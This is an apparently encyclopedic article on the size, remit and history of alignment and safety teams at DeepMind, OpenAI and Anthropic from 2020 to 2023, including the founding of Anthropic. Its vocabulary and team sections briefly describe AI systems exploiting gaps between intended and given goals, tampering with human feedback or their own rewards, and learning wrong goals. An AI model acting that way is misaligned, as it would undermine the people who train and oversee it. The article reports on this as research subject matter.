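# Alignment and safety teams inside DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2020 to 2023

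## Three companies and what they meant by safety

Between 2020 and 2023, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic built several of the world's most capable AI systems and employed most of the people whose job was to make such systems safe. Some of these employees worked on faults in existing products, such as chatbots that stated falsehoods or helped fraudsters. Others were preparing for future systems more capable than humans, which they feared people might fail to control. All three companies also wanted their systems to be powerful and eventually to make money.

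### The companies around 2020

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the oldest of the three companies, in London in 2010. Google agreed to buy it in January 2014, and AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cites press reports that put the price at $400 million to $500 million. By 2020 DeepMind was a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It depended on Alphabet for most of its money and sold nothing directly to consumers. According to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, it employed over 1,000 people and more than tripled its turnover in 2020, to £826.2 million, dealing mainly with other Alphabet companies. In 2019 it had lost £476.6 million and Google had waived a £1.1 billion loan, according to *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020).

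OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit in San Francisco. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said its main duty was to humanity and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because safety advocacy alone would not be enough. That argument, which made building more powerful systems part of the safety mission, was influential in the following years.

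OpenAI needed investors to pay for the computing power that powerful systems required. *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) described a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own any return beyond that. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. On paper, the board could put safety ahead of revenue.

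Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. When it announced the deal, OpenAI (2019) said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover costs but "would mean changing our focus", so it planned to license some of its technology instead. Eleven months later, however, it was selling a product. Microsoft invested again in 2021 and in January 2023, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that Microsoft had no seat on the board.

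Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, its former vice president of safety and policy, founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them. They set it up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind, led the first funding round. When it announced the round, Anthropic (2021) spoke of eventually deploying its systems but expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". By its third round, in May 2023, Anthropic described itself as founded to build AI products as well as to do research.

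### The vocabulary

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) gives an example of failure in which a cleaning robot covers a mess with something it cannot see through. DeepMind's *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) explains why even careful designers should expect such failures. What a person wants is hard to define and measure, so a system can exploit the difference between the goal it was given and the one its designer intended. Even a correct goal can give a system secondary aims, such as tampering with the feedback that people use to train it. A more capable system may also get better at both, leaving people less time to step in. If so, it would be a mistake to wait for very capable systems before studying the problem, which is roughly the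 argument for having alignment teams.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system about as able as people across most intellectual tasks, such as one program that could do the work of an accountant, a translator and a chemist. OpenAI has used different definitions of AGI. In the Charter, it meant "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the Microsoft announcement, it meant a system that reaches world-expert level in more fields than any one person could master. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, conceded that AGI is "a weakly defined term". The definition matters because OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it depends on someone judging that the rival is close to AGI.

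*Capabilities research* makes AI systems better at tasks in general, as opposed to safer. For example, a team might train a larger network on more text so that it answers more exam questions correctly. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. GPT-3, a text-generating system, was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in 2020 but no longer was by the end of 2023.

*Scalable oversight* covers methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot check unaided. In one proposal, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a hard question and a person judges the debate. The term's meaning had shifted a little by 2020. In 2016, Google Research had presented the problem largely as one of limited human feedback, since a system that asked for it too often would annoy people. Kenton and colleagues were concerned with tasks that a person could not evaluate at all, and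 noted that researchers had so far tried the proposed solutions only in toy settings.

*Mechanistic interpretability* means working out what computations a neural network performs by studying its internal parts. For instance, a researcher might look for the components that let a model correctly repeat a name that appeared once earlier in a text. Researchers don't simply ask the system what it is trying to do because, as Kenton and colleagues put it, nobody would know whether to trust the answer. When Anthropic announced a $580 million funding round in 2022, it reported progress in "mathematically reverse engineering" small language models.

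*Red teaming* means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it had outside experts probe the model for false statements, hateful content and information that could help spread weapons.

### Which work counted as safety

Some of the work called "safety" was long-term alignment research, which prepares for systems that nobody has built yet. Some dealt with present harms, such as users generating spam, or models giving worse answers to speakers of certain dialects or stating falsehoods confidently. Policy researchers studied how companies and governments should manage the technology, and they usually produced advice rather than code. Any count of "safety staff" depends on which of these kinds of work it includes, and the companies divided them differently.

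In 2019 OpenAI divided its staff into capabilities, safety and policy, and defined safety as ensuring that AI systems are "aligned with human values". Jacob Hilton, then a researcher there, used nearly the same division in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* in August 2022, but with alignment in place of safety. He split alignment into practical alignment, for the models OpenAI was already selling, and scalable alignment, for models that humans would be unable to supervise. His post listed Applied Safety and Trust and Safety as teams separate from Alignment.

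At DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues took a narrower view. They studied harm that results from a mistake by the system's designers, and set aside malicious use, uneven performance across languages and job losses as important but separate problems. Anthropic's definition was broader. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, where "harmless" included avoiding discriminatory language and refusing to help someone build a bomb. So a project to make a chatbot refuse bomb-making requests was alignment research by Anthropic's definition and probably practical alignment or applied safety at OpenAI, but much of it would have fallen outside the scope of the DeepMind paper.

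Pushmeet Kohli, a principal scientist at DeepMind, rejected a sharp division between safety and capabilities in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The interview's introduction compares AI to a bridge, which isn't kept standing by a few separate "bridge not falling down engineers", because staying up is central to the whole design. If AI is similar, a small safety team proves little about how much a company cares about safety. But the analogy also lets a company count nearly any improvement in reliability as safety work. It fits long-term alignment badly too, because engineers know how to test a bridge, whereas nobody in 2020 had a reliable test for whether a system more able than its supervisors was pursuing the right goal.

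CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used "AI safety" only for technical solutions that make systems operate reliably, which would have excluded the work of policy researchers at OpenAI. It treated matters such as training the people who operate the systems as a separate subject.

### Why language models became both the subject and the product

Until about 2020, most researchers who wrote about alignment imagined a machine that acts in the physical world. They took their examples from cleaning robots, video games and simple simulated grids. Kenton and colleagues suspected that researchers had neglected language systems because they thought these could do little serious harm.

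GPT-3 made that neglect hard to defend. It was a large language model, a network with 175 billion adjustable numbers that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Predicting words well requires a good deal of general competence, and GPT-3 could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples of it in the request. Kenton and colleagues saw this as a reason to move alignment work to language. Companies could deploy such systems sooner than robots, a system that only produces text looked easier to contain, and it might be able to explain itself in words. Askell and colleagues argued more bluntly that the lack of a general and highly capable AI to study had once excused alignment researchers for working on narrow pieces of the problem, but that such an AI was now available.

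Language models were worth both studying and selling because they could do many different tasks. In June 2020 OpenAI (2020), in *OpenAI API*, offered paying customers access to GPT-3 through an interface that takes in text and returns text, for almost any task in English. OpenAI said it was selling access instead of publishing the model partly for safety, because it could cut off customers who abused a model running on its own computers. It also said the revenue would help pay for research, including safety research. In September OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products.

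At first OpenAI reviewed every application before launch. It considered open-ended applications, which let users generate large amounts of text from any request, "especially susceptible to misuse". ChatGPT, which it opened to the public in November 2022, was such an application, though OpenAI had by then trained the underlying model to refuse some requests.

From here on, safety research and product development are hard to separate. A model that follows instructions behaves more as its users intend and is also easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers people prefer, served both purposes.

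People disagreed about whether this trade-off was worthwhile. Askell and colleagues reported two opposite complaints, that alignment is a speculative distraction from the faults of existing systems and that aligning extremely capable systems will be fundamentally different from aligning current ones. They answered the first by treating evaluation of current models as essential safety work. They shared the second worry, but thought an aligned model at the current level was the best place from which to investigate it, and that persistent failure would be a strong argument for caution. That is a reasonable research plan, although success on a chatbot cannot settle whether the method will work on extremely capable systems. Hilton raised a different concern. He believed that GPT-3 and its commercial release had brought much more attention to large language models and "somewhat of a competitive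 spirit". OpenAI had said in its Charter that it feared a competitive race.

### Timeline, 2020 to 2023

- **May 2020:** OpenAI researchers publish the GPT-3 paper.
- **June 2020:** OpenAI launches its first commercial product, paid access to GPT-3.
- **Early 2021:** Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- **January 2022:** OpenAI introduces InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions.
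- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **January 2023:** Microsoft announces a further, multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases its assistant, Claude.
- **April 2023:** Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind.
- **July 2023:** OpenAI sets up the Superalignment team to align AI systems smarter than people.
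- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes written safety conditions for training and releasing its models.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns as chief executive within days.
- **December 2023:** OpenAI publishes its own written framework for handling dangerous capabilities.

### Who the evidence comes from

Nearly everything outsiders know about this work comes from people with a stake in it. Companies choose what to publish, and OpenAI warned in its Charter that it expected to publish less over time. Staff have loyalties, and former staff may also have grievances. Altman reviewed a draft of Hilton's 2022 post, and in March 2026 Hilton, who had long since left OpenAI, warned the post's readers that the company's leadership tends to mislead. Court witnesses testify under oath, but the parties choose them. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI,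 his lawyers called a former safety employee and an expert on nonprofits who charged $1,500 an hour, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who vouched for its commitment to safety, admitted he had held equity in the company worth more than $10 million, as Local News Matters reported. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict did not settle whose account of the company was right.

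## How large the safety teams were and what they were asked to do

Most of what outsiders know about the size of the safety teams comes from employees who mentioned a number in a blog post or in a reply to a reader. The numbers are usually round estimates, and each person chose whom to include. They are still useful evidence of a company's commitment to safety, because good machine-learning researchers were scarce and expensive, and a company that put 30 of them on alignment gave up whatever else they could have built. They are much weaker evidence of influence, since a team of any size can lose an argument about whether to release a model.

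### OpenAI, from seven people to about thirty

The earliest figure is for OpenAI's Reflection team, which had seven people at the end of 2020, when the future founders of Anthropic were leaving. Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* describes it as the main group then working on alignment, not counting the people doing interpretability research. OpenAI later renamed it the Alignment team. Chris Olah led the interpretability research before he left to co-found Anthropic. Most of that research stopped after the split, and most members of his group who stayed at OpenAI moved to other work.

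Seven is almost certainly too low for the number of people at OpenAI who cared about safety and had some hand in it. Hilton cited the figure to show that the alignment team had survived, since four of the seven were still at OpenAI in August 2022 and none had gone to Anthropic. A reader who replied to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* accepted that this was literally true but expected it to mislead people. As this reader understood it, a substantial group had worked at OpenAI because they cared about safety, in a variety of roles, many of them in engineering. A count of safety staff would leave out someone who wrote training code all day because they wanted AI to go well.

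Hilton estimated that in August 2022 OpenAI had about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. He called the division loose because researchers on different teams often worked together. By this estimate, alignment researchers were about 21% of the 145 researchers. Researchers made up around half of OpenAI, which puts the whole company at roughly 290 people, about 10% of them alignment researchers.

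When a reader asked what the 30 worked on, Hilton said his numbers covered only OpenAI's research staff, who did machine-learning and policy research, and not its applied staff, who worked on its commercial activities. The 30 included people working on InstructGPT, on a system that summarised books, on models that criticised their own answers, and on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. They did not include people who tried to make a product less biased by adjusting the text the model received.

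This makes 30 a low estimate for safety in the broad sense, because it probably leaves out people whose job was to stop spammers from using GPT-3. It also makes growth hard to measure. The true increase over the 20 months was probably smaller than the rise from seven to 30, because the seven belonged to a single team and Hilton had left interpretability out, whereas the 30 were supposed to be everyone doing alignment research.

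### Thirty people or ten

One critic thought that 30 was far too high. Replying to Hilton, this person guessed that OpenAI had around 10 full-time equivalents doing safety work, perhaps a few less, and admitted that the guess might be wrong. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is a unit in which two half-time people make one. The choice of whom to count changes OpenAI's apparent priorities a good deal:

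| Who counts as safety staff, August 2022 | Number | Share of 145 researchers | Share of about 290 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and policy researchers, by Hilton's estimate | 45 | 31% | 16% |
| Alignment researchers only, by Hilton's estimate | 30 | 21% | 10% |
| Safety work in FTE, by the critic's estimate | 10 | 7% | 3% |

Part of the gap could come from how part-time work was counted. Hilton wrote that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had recently begun to spend half his time on safety. The critic's method would count him as half a person, while a headcount would include him fully or leave him out. But many of the researchers would have to be part-time for this to explain the whole difference between 30 and 10.

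Most of the gap comes from a disagreement about particular projects. The critic saw InstructGPT as almost entirely capabilities research and saw no obvious safety relevance in WebGPT, which seemed to the critic like one of the more harmful things OpenAI had done. The critic thought that training a model to act on the open internet and rewarding it for human approval would tend to produce systems that are more strategic and harder to understand. If that is right, the people on WebGPT belong with the 100 capabilities researchers. Hilton did not say how many of the 30 worked on each project, so readers could not tell how much reclassifying them would lower that number.

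One person in the discussion replied that nearly all of OpenAI's effect on the speed of AI progress came from its products and from training larger models, so any harm from WebGPT would be small by comparison. Another disputed the critic's claim that people were working on InstructGPT mainly for capabilities reasons. Several of its authors cared a great deal about safety, and this person believed the first two were among them. Someone could think the project had mostly made models more useful, or that a person worried about human extinction should have chosen a different one, without assuming that its authors had wanted to speed up AI progress.

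That objection seems fair, but it only establishes what the researchers were trying to do. If "safety staff" means people a company has assigned to alignment research, 30 is the better number. Hilton worked at OpenAI and got feedback on his draft from colleagues including Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment work and presumably knew how many people were doing it. If the term means people whose work makes AI safer than it would otherwise have been, the count depends on the effects of InstructGPT and WebGPT, which a staff list doesn't show. The critic's figure of 10 is based on an opinion about the value of those projects.

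Some readers objected to Hilton's post, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. One rewrote it as an employee's defence of the cigarette maker Philip Morris, including the concession that most of the staff work on producing and marketing tobacco. Another found the comparison overstated, since Philip Morris was probably more deliberate about deceiving people, but agreed that the post made OpenAI look safer than it was. This complaint doesn't fit Hilton's numbers well, because he listed it as a *correct* impression that most of OpenAI's researchers worked on capabilities, and he gave the ratio.

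In December 2023 he called the post somewhat obsolete and more defensive than he had intended, and he regretted bringing up the Anthropic split, which he felt he had not done justice. He wrote a further retrospective in May 2024. In March 2026 he added a warning to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that many of its claims no longer held and that he had dropped many of the opinions in it. He still roughly stood by the 2024 retrospective on whether the claims had been accurate when he made them, though he had become somewhat more negative. He did not specifically mention the headcounts in the warning. It is a good reason not to use them for years after 2022, but there is less reason to doubt them for 2022 itself.

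A reader pointed out that people had signed agreements with OpenAI not to disparage it, so some of those best placed to correct Hilton may have kept quiet. It is hard to know how much this matters for a routine fact like a staff count.

### What OpenAI's teams were for

OpenAI's 30 alignment researchers worked on either practical alignment, for the company's existing models, or scalable alignment, for models that humans could not supervise. Hilton wrote that the two groups worked closely together and that OpenAI's long-term goal was to build an "alignment MVP", a minimal AI system good enough to help with alignment research.

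*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (Aschenbrenner, 2023) put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven people in March 2023. If Hilton's total of about 30 alignment researchers still held, the team was a little under a quarter of them and perhaps 2% of OpenAI's staff, though the staff had probably grown in the meantime. Aschenbrenner was arguing that far too few people worked on the problem, so a low figure supported his case. But his claim was specific, outsiders could ask about the team, and the figure is compatible with Hilton's total. A few months later, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to do this kind of work on a larger scale.

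Policy Research had about 15 people and included a Governance team that worked on strategy for avoiding existential risk (here, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). Hilton described the Governance team's role as advising OpenAI's leaders, and nothing in his description suggests that it could delay a product. He cited the team as evidence that the leaders took existential risk seriously, as well as several company-wide meetings at which they had told employees that safety work would need to grow.

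Outside these groups, Hilton thought that the Applied Safety, Trust and Safety, Security, Human Data and reinforcement learning teams were all doing work useful for reducing existential risk. Their inclusion shows how broadly safety work can be defined. A security engineer who protects a model's files from theft may do as much for safety as someone who writes alignment papers, but isn't counted among the 30. The reinforcement learning team is a less obvious inclusion, since better reinforcement learning also makes models more capable.

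Hilton thought these researchers had quite a lot of say over their own work. OpenAI's leaders controlled staffing and resources, and so the company's overall direction, but they left particular research directions largely to the researchers. He expected the leaders to welcome any sufficiently talented person who wanted to lead a new alignment effort. If so, a shortage of suitable people limited the group of 30 more than a cap on the budget did. Hilton also thought that OpenAI should focus more on alignment, because an extra researcher would do significantly more good there than in capabilities. Together, these views suggest that the leaders could have tried harder to find such people.

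Hilton's impression, not based on a survey, was that only a minority of employees would name existential risk from AI as their main reason for joining, while many more would name a broader wish to reduce risk or do good. Existential risk was a more common reason among people in safety roles. Capabilities researchers ranged from people who thought it was too early to act on such risks to people who actively looked for ways to help with alignment.

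A much larger, more recent figure comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, where Zico Kolter testified in May 2026 that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads a four-person panel that can halt the release of OpenAI systems it finds unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), an item in The Verge's live coverage of the trial, lists the groups he described. One builds guardrails and runs evaluations, one handles OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities, one trains models to fit human values, one writes the document that specifies how models should behave, and others carry out investigations.

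The figure of 200 is nearly seven times Hilton's 30 from less than four years earlier, but the two counts cover different work. Several of Kolter's groups do work that Hilton had excluded or that hardly existed in 2022. OpenAI is also a far larger company now, and 200 people would be 10% of a company of 2,000 but only 5% of one of 4,000. OpenAI had also dissolved two teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, though Kolter said that other teams were doing some of their research. The total could therefore have risen while fewer people prepared for systems beyond human supervision, a job that Aschenbrenner had thought understaffed with seven people.

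### DeepMind's two alignment teams

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016. By 2022 it had two, called Alignment and Scalable Alignment. In a list of corrections to an outsider's overview of the field, a member of one of the teams put their combined size at 20 to 25 full-time equivalents, excluding a separate team that worked on AGI strategy and governance.

In August 2024 a reader asked DeepMind's safety researchers how large their teams were, and they replied that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible. By then the teams were called AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety, the second of which dealt with dangerous capabilities in new models. The range excluded people working on present-day safety or on adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. The researchers said the teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024.

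These growth rates can be used to estimate earlier headcounts. Dividing 30 and 50 by 1.37 gives 22 to 36 people at the end of 2023. Dividing again by 1.39 gives 16 to 26 at the end of 2022, a range that includes the earlier count of 20 to 25. This match gives some reassurance, but the range is wide and both figures come from the same group of people. The growth rates also depend on where the researchers drew the boundary, a choice they called arbitrary, although they expected other choices to give similar results. It seems safe to say that DeepMind had about two dozen people working on long-term alignment in 2022, and probably fewer than 40 a year later.

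The alignment groups at OpenAI and DeepMind were of similar size in 2022, but DeepMind was a much larger company. If it still had at least the 1,000 employees it had in 2020, its alignment group of 25 made up at most 2.5% of its staff, compared with about 10% at OpenAI.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepMind, because its researchers counted people whose main concern was AGI, while Hilton's 30 included people working on making current models follow instructions. Google DeepMind had other teams for robustness and for improving RLHF. In early 2025 a leader of its AGI safety team described their research as clearly relevant to safety, though he left them out when he discussed the team's cost. If DeepMind had drawn the boundary as OpenAI did, its percentage would have been higher. It is hard to believe it would have been four times higher, but there is no published breakdown to confirm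 this.

The same leader was unsure whether Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder of AI safety research, had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on his team. He was counting only the team's running costs, including salaries and computing. A team of a few dozen people could cost about as much as one of the field's main philanthropic programmes, which helps explain why a company had to weigh even small changes in headcount.

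DeepMind's safety researchers had loose instructions. One of them wrote in 2022 that individuals had agendas but the teams had no unified one, and the range of their work since late 2020 supports this. Some studied how to get a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot check its answers. Others collected examples of systems that had learned the wrong goal in training, tried to stop systems from tampering with their own rewards, or studied how to define an agent mathematically. They also worked on scalable oversight, language model alignment and mechanistic interpretability, though they had not yet published the interpretability work. Part of the job was writing about how AI might lead to catastrophe and explaining the team's views to other researchers.

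The member who supplied the 2022 headcount described the work as a mixture of conceptual and applied research, and placed the team among those who consider alignment "fairly hard", which meant a 10% to 50% chance of doom on the overview's scale. The estimate is very rough, and one person was summarising the opinions of two dozen. But it suggests that these employees saw their task as preventing a disaster, and improving a product as at most a means to that end.

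By 2025 the two teams had merged into one, with four leaders and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor. People still mostly chose their own projects, provided they could persuade Rohin Shah, one of the four leaders, that the work could plausibly help and could find enough colleagues to join them. Shah had once thought the team should work on whatever seemed most important, but he had come to prefer research that Google would eventually use or that needed a large company's computing power and models. This change suggests that DeepMind's safety researchers had more freedom in earlier years to pursue questions unrelated to anything Google was building.

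The strategy and governance team's task was closer to that of OpenAI's Governance team. A leader of DeepMind's technical safety work welcomed the team's growth and argued that technical and governance research depended on each other. For example, a rule requiring companies to test models for deception is useful only if somebody knows how to run the test. The technical researchers therefore wanted to design safety methods and governance rules together, and they described similar ties with DeepMind's Ethics Team.

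### Anthropic and the rest of the field

Anthropic's safety share depends even more on definitions. The company spread safety work across the whole organisation, so there was no obvious department to count. Under its broad definition of alignment, an engineer who trained its assistant to be more helpful and honest was doing alignment research, so most of its early researchers might qualify. Excluding projects that mainly made models more useful, as Hilton's critic did, would give a much smaller number.

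Shah estimated in early 2025 that Anthropic's safety team was probably substantially larger than his own team at DeepMind. He thought OpenAI's had varied drastically in size but had probably been about as large as DeepMind's before people began to leave. He was explaining why his team looked productive, given that DeepMind and Anthropic had published similar numbers of AGI safety papers over 2023 and 2024 and OpenAI had published fewer. He was recruiting at the time, and he called his own method very dumb. His remark about Anthropic's size is more credible than his remark about productivity, because a recruiter has little to gain from telling applicants that a rival has the bigger team. If he was right, Anthropic's team had probably passed the 30 to 50 people that DeepMind reported in August 2024. His estimate is weak evidence about 2021 or 2022, when Anthropic was a small company.

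All these teams were small compared with the effort to make AI more capable. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner estimated that the world had about 300 alignment researchers in early 2023 and plausibly 100,000 people doing capabilities research in machine learning, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300. The capabilities figure is very rough. He supported it with the attendance of a single conference, which was 30,000, and many of those people would never have worked on a frontier model. Inside OpenAI, Hilton's figures give a ratio of about 1 to 3.

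OpenAI's 30 and DeepMind's 20 to 25 together come to only about a sixth of Aschenbrenner's 300. Even with Anthropic added, much of the field must have worked elsewhere. The companies' researchers had access to frontier models and the computing power needed to experiment on them, which most of the others lacked.

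## Why safety-minded staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic

Anthropic's founders gave up access to frontier models and computing power when they left OpenAI in the winter of 2020 to 2021. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei was leaving after nearly five years. He had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set the research direction with Sutskever. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably do less product development and more research. The announcement gave no sign of a quarrel. Altman said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with them, and Amodei had thanked Altman at a staff meeting earlier that month and said that they all shared the goal of safe AGI.

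The staff meeting ended abruptly. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy work, typed "I love you all" into the chat. OpenAI then removed him and six others from the call, closed their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely. Kevin Roose, a journalist who interviewed more than 150 people, described the meeting in *The Atlantic* in September 2026, and 龙 summarised his article in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*.

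Another Chinese summary of Roose's article, 凤凰网's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), says the seven had prepared in a secret Slack group, where they discussed which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they would need. They called the exit negotiations "The Divorce". The two sides discussed how many employees could follow, how long each side would have to avoid poaching the other's staff, whether the leavers could take internal research, and whether either side could criticise the other in public. If they agreed not to criticise each other, that would help explain why most of the detailed testimony came years later.

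### Who left and what they had built

Readers of a forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, had to work out the rest of the list from Twitter and LinkedIn over the following weeks, and found people who had left as late as February 2021. This is probably why counts of the group vary. Seven people lost access during the meeting, while reports of 11 or more include people who left later.

| Person | Work at OpenAI |
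|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Led the safety team, then directed research and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy; had earlier co-led the language project |
| Tom Brown | Led the engineering of GPT-3 |
| Benjamin Mann | Second author of the GPT-3 paper |
| Jared Kaplan | Led research on scaling laws, part-time |
| Sam McCandlish | Research on scaling laws |
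| Chris Olah | Led interpretability research |
| Jack Clark | Policy director |
| Tom Henighan | Technical safety research |
| Amanda Askell, Danny Hernandez | Policy research |

About half of these people were known mainly for making models more capable. Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote a January 2020 paper on *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. They measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Loss fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is computing power, so ten times as much computing power cut it by about 11%. The gain looks small, but it was predictable, so a company could estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying to train it. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 four months after the paper.

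OpenAI's main alignment group, the Reflection team, by contrast, did not move to Anthropic. By Hilton's account, none of its seven members was at Anthropic in August 2022, though three had left OpenAI, including Paul Christiano, its former leader. Several of Anthropic's founders had nonetheless worked on safety at OpenAI. Dario Amodei had started out there as the leader of the safety team and co-wrote the Reflection team's paper on summarising text. Daniela Amodei had overseen the safety and policy teams, and Olah and Henighan had both worked on safety full-time.

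The former OpenAI staff set up Anthropic in early 2021 as a Delaware public benefit corporation. If its directors neglect the stated public purpose, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue, so the public cannot enforce that purpose.

### Safety, but not slower scaling

Christiano gave one of the earliest first-hand statements linking the split to safety. Replying to Hilton's post in 2022, he wrote that OpenAI had meaningfully sped up AI progress and had not adequately considered the downside. He said "plenty of safety-focused folk" had pushed back against decisions that sped things up, and that this was related to many of the departures, though not directly to his own. He is a fairly good witness because he had known both sides and was working for neither when he wrote this. Hilton added to his post that the split was more complicated than he could explain there.

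Some of those who left had themselves done much to speed up AI development. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Dario Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the largest model it could as fast as possible but not release it immediately, because a lead over competitors would leave time to make the model safe.

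He also had a safety reason for wanting better language models. His team had used human feedback to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model able to have "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", but GPT-1 was too weak for that.

So the disagreement over safety was about what to do with large models once they were built, including how quickly to sell access and who should decide, rather than whether to build them. Amodei's plan depended on OpenAI holding its models back, but OpenAI put GPT-3 on sale in June 2020, within weeks of publishing the paper about it. Someone who thinks scaling itself is the danger could reasonably say that Amodei had helped create the problem he was complaining about, though this doesn't imply that his complaint was insincere.

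There is some sworn evidence that Amodei cared about safety well before he had a rival company to promote. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Joshua Achiam testified that he had called Musk's rushed approach to AGI reckless in a meeting, and that Musk had called him a jackass. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Amodei and another colleague, David Luan, later gave Achiam a trophy with a golden jackass and the inscription "Never stop being a jackass for safety." This evidence is slight, but Achiam works for OpenAI and had no reason to flatter the head of Anthropic.

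### Distrust of Altman and Brockman

Amodei has put more weight on trust than on any particular safety dispute. In an interview reported by The Decoder, he said he left because he had stopped believing that OpenAI's leaders were sincere, not because of technical disagreements. He had led the GPT-3 project, but people above him made the important decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. He said that working for someone "who's not an honest person" meant contributing to something bad. Business Today (2026) reported that he told Bloomberg much the same in June 2026, asking why anyone would argue with a person "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

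Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of *The Wall Street Journal* interviewed current and former employees of both companies for a 2026 article that To Vima republished. In their account, Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI in 2018 on condition that neither co-founder Greg Brockman nor Sutskever would be in charge. Altman agreed. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire him if he did a bad job. Amodei thought the two promises conflicted.

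A worse argument followed about two years later. Altman accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and said another executive had told him so. Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began shouting at him.

Roose describes a quieter dispute that bears more directly on safety. While OpenAI was testing GPT-3 privately with customers, Amodei asked Altman for a list of the customers he had approved. According to 龙's summary, Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. Controlling who could use a powerful model would require an accurate list, though the omission could have been careless rather than deliberate.

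Testimony at the trial partly supported the general complaint. Altman testified that he was completely trustworthy when Musk's lawyer put to him accusations by Amodei and others. Parameter reported that Sutskever had testified the day before that he had documented a pattern of misleading behaviour by Altman. Sutskever's similar view is significant because he was not an ally of Amodei, who had opposed letting him run OpenAI. However, his testimony does not confirm any of the particular incidents from 2018 to 2020.

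### Products, Microsoft and the plan to sell AGI to governments

Arguments over funding began long before GPT-3 went on sale. In 2017 Musk was withdrawing his support, and OpenAI needed other funders. An adviser Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies and governments coordinate. In the *Journal*'s account, Brockman turned this into an idea for raising money by selling AGI to governments. When asked which governments, he named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting, according to To Vima's text of the *Journal* article.

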